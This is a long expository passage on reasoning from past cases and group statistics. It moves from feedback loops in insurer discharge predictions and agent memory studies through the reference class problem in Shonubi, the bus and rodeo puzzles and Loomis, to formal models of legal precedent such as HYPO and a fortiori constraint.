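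The study found no significant change in how many days members spent in hospital, so these figures do not show that the shorter stays did harm. But they do show that recorded days depend on price as well as medical need, so a case base built from the seven plans would predict shorter stays than one built from the others, even for patients with the same injuries. Traditional Medicare also raises the daily charge to the patient sharply after about 20 days. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) set out to measure how this increase affects the length of stays. If many patients in a case base left around day 20, the designer would need to consider this charge before treating day 20 as a sign of how long recovery takes.

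Suppose patient A left on day 17 because his cover ended, and he was not yet fit to go. The record then shows only that he needed more than 17 days. With the same profile value of 0.85, he still supports a lower limit of 2 days for the woman but no longer supports an upper limit. The upper limit of 32 days came from him alone, so the credible set becomes C's range of 15 to 65 days, which more than doubles the longest stay that the evidence allows.

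### Outcomes that nobody could observe

If the insurer ends cover for every patient like A, it never finds out how they would have done with another two weeks. Doctors face a more serious version of this problem when they treat patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors expect him to remain severely impaired if he ever wakes. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, his death hides the mistake, because anyone who later looks up his case will find a patient with a poor prognosis who died.

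Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often such records are misleading. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation. For 1,431, nobody could know what would have happened with full treatment. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 because they expected poor brain recovery, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, perhaps after less than full treatment. Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each of these 1,431 cases. Each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

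At least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more in 913 cases (64 percent), and all the experts did so in 227 (16 percent). At least one put it at 5 percent or more in 443 cases, and all did so in 70.

These are the opinions of experts who knew that the patients had died. A case also counts toward the 64 percent if just one expert in the group saw even a very small chance of recovery, so the figure does not show that most of these patients could have been saved. The unanimous cases are harder to dismiss. A case base that recorded all 1,431 as proof of a hopeless condition would be too pessimistic, although nobody can say by how much.

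Patients whose treatment continued provide a better test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome. Doctors had tested the reflexes of 29 of those 33 in the first week, and five had shown no pupil or corneal reflexes, a standard warning sign. If doctors had withdrawn treatment because of that sign, those five patients would have died, and their deaths would have been recorded as correct predictions.

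The study also partly supports current practice. No patient with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients excluded because doctors had withdrawn life support, and found that their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly. They conclude that self-fulfilling predictions are unlikely to be the main explanation for their results, but they cannot rule them out.

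The insurer could learn about its own mistakes in the same way, but only from patients who stayed beyond day 17. Some might pay for the extra days themselves. They would probably be richer than the other patients and might differ in health too, so their recoveries would be an imperfect guide.

### When recommendations return as cases

The problem grows when the retain step stores the results of the system's own recommendations as new cases. In the rehabilitation unit, this could raise the system's confidence without improving the evidence behind it.

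Suppose the insurer starts with the 20 similar patients, of whom 17 had gone home by day 17. It then ends cover on day 17 for every new patient of this kind, and all of them leave because they cannot afford to stay. After 20 new patients, 37 of the 40 in the case base (92.5 percent) were home by day 17. After 80 new patients, the figure is 97 out of 100, although patients are not recovering any faster. If 15 percent of the new patients needed longer, as before, then 12 of the 80 left too early, and the system has stored all 12 as evidence that 17 days are enough.

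The checks described above would not reveal this. If the insurer deletes its older cases to keep the case base current, every remaining stay is 17 days long. The estimated profile is then 1 in every band, and the credible set shrinks to day 17 alone. The next patient also leaves on day 17, so the prediction appears correct.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision affects an outcome that later becomes training data. The loop can also distort the data in the opposite direction. If a model warns that a patient is likely to return to hospital and a nurse's follow-up visit prevents the return, the useful warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

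*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates such a loop with a model that begins without bias and recommends content to two groups of users. A positive decision raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20 percent, a negative decision lowers it by the same amount, and the model learns from the results. After about 10,000 steps, its predictions settle at roughly 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The drift stops at about the size of each decision's effect, so it could be much larger for the insurer, whose decision to end a patient's cover can determine almost entirely when she leaves.

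Good accuracy figures do not rule out harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of a cancer treatment with severe side effects. Doctors use a prediction model to decide who should receive it, and as a result they withhold it from patients with fast-growing tumours, who would benefit, and give it to patients who would not. After deployment, the model still distinguishes well between patients with good and bad outcomes, partly because the untreated patients do badly, as it predicted.

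Experiments have measured a related loop in language-model agents. These agents carry out tasks in several steps, and many store their past work to consult similar examples later. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on computer networks. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples. The researchers varied what each agent added to its stored examples and measured the percentage of tasks it got right.

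| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The hospital agent did worse with about 2,400 unchecked cases than with its original 100. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any errors. To test whether those errors caused the decline, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases with correct answers. Its performance improved, and the advantage grew over time when the agent was storing every result. A wrong stored answer can therefore do more harm when its case closely matches the new one.

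Checking by a language model helped the hospital agent a great deal, but it left the driving agent worse off than if it had stored nothing. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting cases that had led to poor results. This helped when they judged results against known answers, but when a language model did the judging, the network agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that wrote general rules from their past attempts and kept them for later tasks with agents that discarded such rules after one use. The agents that discarded their rules did better in all four comparisons. The largest gap was on simulated household tasks, where an agent based on the model Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 percent of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7 percent when it kept them. The smallest gap was on the same tasks with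 a stronger model, where the success rates were 96.0 and 92.7 percent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad rule leads to a bad attempt, from which the agent derives the same rule again. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that keeping rules hurts. In most of the settings they checked, rules that came from attempts influenced by suspect rules were more often suspect themselves, but harder tasks could explain the same pattern. They also point out that deleting a rule leaves behind the attempts it influenced. If the insurer dropped its day-17 recommendation, the records of patients who had left because of it would still be in the case base.

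Storing past attempts was not harmful in itself. Agents that kept a plain record of each attempt and its result succeeded 53.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 40.6 percent for a standard agent that carried nothing over from earlier tasks. In these simulated tasks, though, the agents received accurate reports of whether each attempt had worked. The insurer has no such reports, but it could partly fill this gap by asking a doctor to examine each patient before cover ends and storing the doctor's finding separately from the date the patient left.

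## Statistics about a group and proof about one person

A doctor's examination before cover ends would give the insurer a fact about the woman in the rehabilitation unit, whereas the 17 out of 20 figure is about other people. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for half a century over whether facts about other people can be enough to decide a case against one person. Most of their examples involve defendants, but their arguments apply to her case too.

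### The same person in many groups

To estimate the probability that the woman will be fit to go home by day 17, someone has to choose a group of past patients, called the reference class, and count how many had left by then. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. The rates in those classes can differ, and counting alone does not determine which rate to use for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

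Suppose she lives alone, and the insurer's records contain these groups:

| Group she belongs to | Patients | Home by day 17 | Share | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a fracture | 4,000 | 2,800 | 70% | 69–71% |
| Women aged 75 to 85 with a hip fracture | 600 | 330 | 55% | 51–59% |
| Those who also live alone | 150 | 60 | 40% | 33–48% |
| The 20 most similar, counting walking ability too | 20 | 17 | 85% | 64–95% |

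If an insurer ended cover on day 17 whenever most of the group had gone home, it would keep paying if it used the third row and stop if it used the fourth. The narrower groups look fairer because they take account of more facts about her, but they contain fewer people, so the confidence interval, which allows for chance, widens from a few points to about 30. If the insurer keeps adding facts, the group will eventually contain only her, and her length of stay isn't known yet.

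The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't always pick out one class. The insurer might have reliable figures for women who live alone and for women who walk well, but too little data on women who do both. The insurer also can't use a group defined by pneumonia if nobody recorded who had it.

Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem remains even if we treat a probability as a degree of belief about her instead of a frequency in a group. Someone must still decide which facts about her the belief should fit, because a belief that doesn't have to fit the evidence is no guide to action. He concludes that the basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. On this view, "85 percent" is incomplete until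 somebody adds "given her age, fracture, walking ability and living alone". A case manager who saw the full sentence might notice that it leaves out the condition of her lungs.

Devanesan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. He replies to a proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, and says the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations matter.

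In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, Edward Cheng offers courts a way to choose a reference class using model selection, a branch of statistics that compares models by how well they fit the data and penalises them for complexity. A model that also splits patients by whether they live alone will usually fit past stays a little better, but courts would choose it only if the improvement outweighed the penalty for the extra feature. This would stop the insurer from picking whichever group gives the earliest date, though the method can compare only groups that somebody has data to form.

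*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. An insurer that predicts 10,000 stays can find groups for which its forecasts are wrong and correct those forecasts. The woman would benefit only if her trouble showed up in one of those groups.

### Shonubi's seven earlier trips

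In *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), an American court had to decide whether it could use a reference class to add years to a man's sentence. On 10 December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport in New York X-rayed Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Lagos via Amsterdam, and saw foreign bodies in his digestive tract. Over two days he passed 103 balloons. A chemist picked four at random, multiplied the average weight of heroin in them by 103, and estimated the total at 427.4 grams. A jury convicted Shonubi of importing heroin and of possessing it with intent to distribute.

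Federal guidelines tied the sentence to the total quantity of drugs, including drugs from related conduct that prosecutors had not charged. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips and assumed that he had carried the same amount each time. Eight trips at 427.4 grams each came to 3,419.2 grams. That raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Weinstein sentenced him to 151. In 1993 the appeal court set the sentence aside. It said that past cases required "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

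Weinstein then held a second hearing. He obtained the weights that 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers had been carrying when officers arrested them at JFK in the same period. The government's expert, David Boyum, had a computer pick seven of these loads at random and add them up, 100,000 times. Boyum concluded that there was a 75 percent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven trips.

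David Schum, one of two experts the court had appointed, put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons and thought about swallowing them. He concluded that smugglers learn to carry more with practice. He therefore assumed that Shonubi carried the smallest load among the 117 on his first trip and more on each later trip, up to 427.4 grams. Weinstein built his own model, which also allowed for the chance that Shonubi had carried no heroin on some trips.

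| How the total was estimated | Grams over all trips counted |
|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 |
| Average of the 117 for seven trips, plus the last load | 3,452 |
| Schum, loads rising in equal steps | 1,930 |
| Schum, slower learning | 1,479 |
| Weinstein, every trip more likely than not to have involved heroin | 2,110 |
| Weinstein, only trips at least 95 percent likely to have involved heroin | 752 |

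The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, although all concern the same man and three use the same 117 smugglers. They also fall on both sides of the guideline boundaries at one and three kilograms. Weinstein settled on between one and three kilograms. With an increase for Shonubi's perjury at trial, this produced the same sentence of 151 months.

The appeal court set the sentence aside again. Newman wrote that the records of the 117 smugglers "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had carried. Sentencing facts usually needed only to be more likely than not, and Boyum's figure of 75 percent was well above that, so the court objected to the kind of evidence rather than the probability. Because the government had already had two chances, Newman ordered a sentence for the 427.4 grams alone, plus the increase for perjury, which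 lowered the offence level from 34 to 30.

He wanted better evidence before a judge could count uncharged conduct, because the guidelines punished it as severely as if a jury had convicted the defendant of it. He did not distrust statistics in general, and he left open that data on other smugglers might help once the government had some specific evidence. Weinstein also had worries about the guidelines, and his final sentencing opinion, also called *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), has a part headed "Guideline Injustices".

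Weinstein had asked why the court accepted an estimate from four balloons to 103 but would not accept one from known loads to unknown loads. Newman replied that Shonubi had never objected to the balloon estimate, and that it rested on what he himself had done. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, had a better answer. The chemist chose the four balloons at random, so they should not differ systematically from the rest. The 117 smugglers were not a random sample, because they had all been caught, and Shonubi had not been caught on his seven earlier trips. If officers catch heavier loads more often, the 117 smugglers' loads would overstate what he carried on those trips.

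Colyvan, Regan and Ferson treat the case as an instance of the reference class problem in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*. Shonubi belonged to the class of Nigerian heroin swallowers at JFK, but he also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector smuggles no heroin. Nobody would sentence him on the average for toll collectors, because we understand smuggling well enough to know that a toll collector's job has little to do with it. It is much harder to say whether an experienced smuggler's first trip should be grouped with other people's first trips or with his own last one.

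Later rulings still apply the requirement and allow some estimates. In *United States v. Persaud*, the Second Circuit let a judge estimate the quantity of drugs in an unseized shipment from the weights of other shipments in the case and other evidence. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), it required prosecutors to present specific evidence of quantity, or evidence from which a jury can logically extrapolate it. These rulings favour evidence about the defendant's own dealings, but such evidence wasn't enough in 1993, when the court refused to multiply Shonubi's last load by eight.

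### The rodeo and the bus

Philosophers have tried to explain what such statistics lack by inventing cases in which the reference class is undisputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits the best-known examples to L. Jonathan Cohen, Charles Nesson and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Cohen's 1977 example, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. The organiser issued no tickets and sues one spectator, chosen arbitrarily, for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1 percent. A civil court asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the organiser should win. By the same argument, he could sue all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

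One night in 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car, and she could not say whose bus it was. Only one company had a franchise to run a bus route on that street, but the state's highest court ruled against her because a private or chartered bus could also have been there. Philosophers discuss a similar case, the bus puzzle, in which one company runs, say, 80 percent of the buses in town. Most people think that this figure alone should not make the company liable, although they would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80 percent of the time.

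Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the fact it is used to prove. A witness normally reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but the company's share of the traffic would be 80 percent whichever bus caused the accident.

By this test, part of the insurer's evidence does concern the woman, because her age and weak walking will affect how fast she recovers. But the insurer converts these into a date using other patients' discharge dates, which have no causal link to her recovery. A physiotherapist's note that she climbed stairs yesterday would be better evidence, because her strength led to the note.

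David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a different test, sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If a red bus had made Smith swerve, a good witness would probably not have said it was blue. The rodeo's count of 499 would be the same even if this spectator had paid. They add that courts have a practical reason to care about sensitivity, because a spectator who expects to lose in court whether or not he pays has less reason to pay.

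The insurer's recommendation fails this test because the system would recommend day 17 even if the woman had pneumonia. Anyone can check this without settling the philosophical question, by changing the relevant fact and running the system again to see whether the recommendation changes. The point about incentives also applies, since the unit has little reason to send its findings to the insurer if no examination of her can change the date.

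But the sensitivity test cannot help with choosing the group. *Statistical Evidence* (2013), a later defence of the test, assumes almost throughout that the statistics capture the relevant frequencies, arguing that the same problem arises for an eyewitness who is right 70 percent of the time. That assumption is fair in a debate about buses, but an insurer has to find out whether it is true of its own figures.

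In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer argues that evidence about individuals also rests on generalisations, and he doubts that any evidence lacks a statistical basis. We believe a witness about the colour of a bus because people who see a bus in decent light usually get its colour right. Lewis Ross also notes, in a survey of the debate, that one could assess a witness using a reference class of other witnesses, and that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical. On Schauer's view, a chest X-ray of the woman also depends on statistics, because a doctor trusts it based on how often past X-rays were right.

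This reply is correct, so we can't fault the insurer merely for using group data. But the X-ray and the discharge figures aren't equally good evidence. The generalisation behind the X-ray starts from an observation of her lungs, while the one behind day 17 starts from her age, her fracture and how she walked when she arrived. Both can mislead, but only the X-ray result depends on whether she is ill now.

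Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, goes further and argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a civil judgment or even a criminal conviction. On this view, the insurer could in principle rely on numbers alone if they were good enough. But the figures in the table above range from 40 to 85 percent, so someone would first have to defend the insurer's choice of figure. Steele and Colyvan see this as the weakness of bare statistics. They place such cases at the extreme end of a continuum, where the whole result depends on one model and anyone who doubts the model can challenge the result.

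In another paper, Ross argues that courts can also do victims a serious injustice by rejecting bare statistics. He considers victims who know which group of companies may have harmed them but cannot show which one did. California's Supreme Court faced such a case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), brought by a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many firms had made the drug and she could not identify the maker, so the court allowed claims against manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

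In that case the better evidence had disappeared decades earlier, but in the rehabilitation unit a nurse with a stethoscope could collect some better evidence in a few minutes.

### Probability and the amount of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished two quantities that a figure such as 85 percent does not separate. Probability is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and weight is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way it increases the weight, because it leaves us with "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

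Suppose a large study finds that one patient in ten like the woman has pneumonia. Of those without it, 92 percent are home by day 17, and of those with it, 22 percent. Before anyone examines her, the probability is

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.85

After an accurate examination, the probability that the insurer's conclusion is correct is either 0.92 or 0.22. Both figures carry more evidential weight than the 0.85, even though 0.22 is much lower.

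The 0.85 also depends on the share of one in ten, which came from past patients. If half the patients on her unit now have pneumonia, the probability falls to

0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.57

The insurer's system would still report 85 percent, and more past patients from ordinary months would not correct it.

Weight can explain the rodeo case without a special category of evidence. The organiser has only one number and has not asked the spectator where he got in, who was with him or whether anyone saw him pay. If nothing more could be found, the 50.1 percent would still be a poor basis for a judgment, though the court could no longer blame the organiser for failing to look.

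Keynes was unsure how the weight of evidence should affect what people do, since one can always collect more evidence and must stop somewhere. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good partly answered this by proving that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value. An examination isn't quite free, but its burden is small compared with a week of pneumonia at home.

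### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a score built from group data in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), with an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

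The sentencing judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. He also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. Loomis received consecutive sentences that included six years in prison. He appealed, partly because he had a right to an individual sentence and COMPAS had compared him with a group.

Bradley accepted much of his description. Northpointe's own guide said that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent. The department expected staff to disagree with the program in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the program did not account for. Northpointe's guide said staff should be encouraged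 to override the computed risk where appropriate.

The court nevertheless let judges consider the score, reasoning that more information helps them tailor a sentence to the individual. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court required any report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual", that the company keeps the weights secret, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

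Loomis lost. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Bradley concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The court therefore did not have to decide whether such a score could justify a sentence that the other evidence did not support, although Bradley wrote that letting a score decide the sentence would raise constitutional problems.

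Loomis's case also differs from Shonubi's because the statistics were used to predict whether he would commit a crime, rather than to establish whether he already had. A record might have existed of Shonubi carrying heroin on an earlier trip, but no record can exist of a crime that Loomis might commit in future. A rule that demanded specific evidence of a future crime would therefore forbid prediction altogether. The insurer's case involves both a forecast of how fast the woman will recover and a present fact that someone can check, whether she has pneumonia.

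Justice Shirley Abrahamson added in her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges who consider such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning about it on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017 (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), so the ruling stood.

Scholars doubted that the warnings would work. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica for *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will, other things being equal, make a minimum sentence much less likely regardless of the instructions. The Harvard Law Review's comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objected that the warnings do not convey how strong the criticisms of these tools are, and that judges are poorly placed to evaluate the tools. The warning about groups is especially hard to follow because the opinion does not explain how far a judge sentencing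 one person should discount a rate that applies to people like him.

Better statistics would not remove that difficulty. Designers often check that a score is calibrated within groups, so that, for example, 60 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women with a score of 7 reoffend. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that, contrary to a common interpretation, this does not show that a 7 means the same for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that half the men with a 7 are under 25 and 80 percent of them reoffend, while 40 percent of the older half do. The score is still correct for men as a whole, but for a man of 50 it overstates the rate among men in his age group by 20 points.

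## Precedent as a stricter test than likeness

The score Loomis received estimates what people like him will do, and a Wisconsin judge may give it little weight. But the ruling in his appeal is a precedent, which the state's lower courts have to follow.

The offenders behind the score are evidence about the future, so a judge with better evidence can set them aside. But later courts must respect a precedent even if they would have decided otherwise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that precedent "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". The duty has limits, and in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) the US Supreme Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command".

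Likeness alone cannot settle when a precedent binds, because no two disputes are identical and the side that a precedent hurts can always find a difference. Courts need a test for which differences free them from the precedent, and researchers in AI and law have been trying to define one precisely since the 1980s.

### Arguing both sides from the same cases

Kevin Ashley built the best-known early program, HYPO, for his 1987 doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. HYPO generates arguments about US trade secret law from a case base of 30 cases. Trade secrets are hard to define, as van Woerkom (2025) explains in his dissertation, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, so HYPO represents each dispute by factors. A factor is a pattern of facts that tends to strengthen or weaken the claim of the plaintiff, the company that says someone took its secret. Examples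 include how far outsiders already know the information and how much the company spent developing it.

Each factor favours one side, unlike the features in an ordinary similarity measure. A difference between two cases in HYPO can therefore make the plaintiff's case stronger than the precedent, whereas any difference between two patients lowered their score in the weighted average described earlier.

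Suppose a firm sues a rival over a recipe. The firm kept the recipe in a safe and had its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but it had also shown the recipe to a supplier. HYPO looks for the precedents that have most in common with the dispute and builds an argument in three steps:

1. For the firm, it cites a case in which the owner had also used a safe and agreements, and won.
2. For the rival, it distinguishes that case, which means pointing out a difference that matters: the earlier owner had told no outsiders. It also cites a counterexample, in which an owner who had told a supplier lost.
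3. For the firm again, it distinguishes the counterexample, because that owner had no confidentiality agreements.

HYPO also generates hypothetical cases, for instance by increasing the number of outsiders who know the recipe, to test the limits of an argument. A person still has to weigh the arguments, but can see the strongest one against a recommendation as well as the strongest one for it. The insurer's case manager, by contrast, sees nothing about the three similar patients who stayed longer or what set them apart.

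### When a precedent leaves no choice

The philosopher John Horty later isolated the situation in which the losing side has nothing left to distinguish. Van Woerkom's dissertation sets out his rule. A precedent forces the same outcome in the present case if two conditions hold:

- every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent is also there in the present case;
- every factor against that side in the present case was also there in the precedent.

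If X and Y are the factors for and against the winner in the precedent, and X′ and Y′ are the factors for and against the same side in the new case, that side must win again when X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, "with even stronger reason". For example, if the owner of a secret won with a weaker case, an owner with a stronger one must win too.

This test can reject a very similar case and accept a much less similar one. In the invented example below, the owner of the secret won both earlier cases.

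| Factor | Favours | Present case | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner took measures to protect the secret | Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant had signed a confidentiality agreement | Owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outsiders knew the secret | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anyone could work it out from the product | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
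| Owner had spent little on developing it | Defendant | No | No | Yes |

Case A matches the present case on five of the six factors, so with equal weights it scores 0.83. Case B matches on two and scores 0.33. A program that returned the most similar case would cite A, but A does not require a decision for the owner. Outsiders know the secret in the present case but did not in A, so the court in A never had to weigh that fact. B does require a decision for the owner. The owner in B won with one factor in favour and three against, while the present owner has that same factor and two others in favour, and only one of the three against.

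If no precedent forces an outcome, the court may choose. In *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) give the formal condition that the case base must still be consistent after the court adds its decision. That decision then constrains later courts.

The rule also works for facts that come in degrees, as long as one end of the scale favours one outcome. Suppose the insurer treats its own past decisions to end cover on day 17 as precedents, and that greater age, weaker walking and pneumonia all count against ending it. Patient A, whose likeness to the woman in the rehabilitation unit scored 0.94, does not force the same decision for her, because he scored 5 for walking and she scores 4, a small difference in her favour. A man of 88 with the same fracture who scored 3 for walking would be a stronger precedent against her, although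 he resembles her less.

Suppose the man's file records that he had no pneumonia, and hers is blank. A similarity search can fill in the blank and continue, but under van Woerkom's definition the man's case cannot force the end of her cover until somebody establishes that she has no pneumonia either. An earlier version of the definition allowed the precedent to apply despite such a blank. Van Woerkom proves that, under the revised definition, filling in a blank in the present case can never undo an outcome that a precedent already forces. This guarantee is close to what evidence sufficiency requires, at least for the factors on the list.

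But the definition treats a blank in the precedent differently. Van Woerkom reads it as a sign that the recorded factors were enough for the decision. So if the older man's file has no entry for pneumonia, his case requires ending the woman's cover even if she is known to have it. This is defensible for a court, because judges give reasons and can be presumed to have mentioned what they relied on. In an insurer's file, a blank may only mean that nobody checked the man for pneumonia.

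### How often precedents agree

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues ran the test on existing datasets in a 2024 article with the same main title as the dissertation. They treated each row of data as a precedent and its label as the decision. They used logistic regression, a statistical method, to set the direction of each feature, such as whether greater age points towards reoffending or away from it.

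They counted a case as consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome, and as a landmark if no other case forced the outcome it actually had.

| Data | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of a fictional telephone company | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 90 | 91.2% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Reoffending in Broward County, Florida | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
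| Ages and earlier offences, labelled by a rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
| Dutch law on wrongful acts | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |

A high percentage in the last column can be misleading. Precedents for the telephone customers rarely conflict because they rarely apply. Of the 7,010 customers, 6,009 are landmarks and only about 300 are inconsistent, so for at least four in five, the other cases force neither outcome.

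Adding more cases cannot close every gap. Van Woerkom and colleagues give the example of a man of 45 with seven earlier offences, in a small case base where everyone rated high-risk is younger and everyone rated low-risk has fewer offences, so neither group settles his case. They prove that if age and number of offences have no upper limit, every finite case base leaves some case like his undecided.

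The Broward County data have the opposite problem. ProPublica collected them for its study of COMPAS, the program that scored Loomis, and they record whether each person reoffended within two years. Other cases force the actual outcome for 5,785 of the 5,873 people and the opposite outcome for 5,400, so at least nine people in ten have precedents for both outcomes.

Two cases account for much of this conflict. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend. Under the test, nobody with less against them on every feature should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences reoffended, and her case conflicts with those of 2,296 people who had more against them but did not reoffend.

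Inconsistency is unsurprising in these data, because the labels record whether people reoffended rather than decisions made by following earlier cases. When van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and earlier offences and replaced the labels with the predictions of a simple rule, consistency rose to 100 percent. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone of any age with more than three.

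The insurer's discharge dates are also outcomes, and one frail patient's quick recovery does not require the next patient to recover as quickly. Only the coverage decisions in its records could sensibly serve as precedents.

### Which way a factor points

The test requires someone to set a direction for every factor, but some factors have no fixed direction. The fictional welfare benefit pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance therefore helps some applicants and hurts others, and consistency was only 48.5 percent. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the rule to match, consistency reached 100 percent.

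Combinations of factors cause similar problems. In an example from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go.

Setting the directions from the data also carries a risk. Simple correlation, an alternative method, ranked white defendants in the Broward County data as the group least likely to reoffend, even though 40 percent of them had reoffended, compared with 28 percent of Asian defendants. The correlation for Asian defendants had to be close to zero because there were so few of them.

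Recording a factor as present or absent also hides its strength. One owner may protect a secret with guards and a safe, another with a rubber stamp. CATO, a successor to HYPO that teaches law students to argue from cases, links specific factors to broader ones, such as the information being valuable. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist, objects that formal models with such layers give wrong outcomes in some cases because they ignore how strongly the specific factors establish the broader ones. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) answers his criticisms of van Woerkom's version.

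### Conflicts as a sign of missing factors

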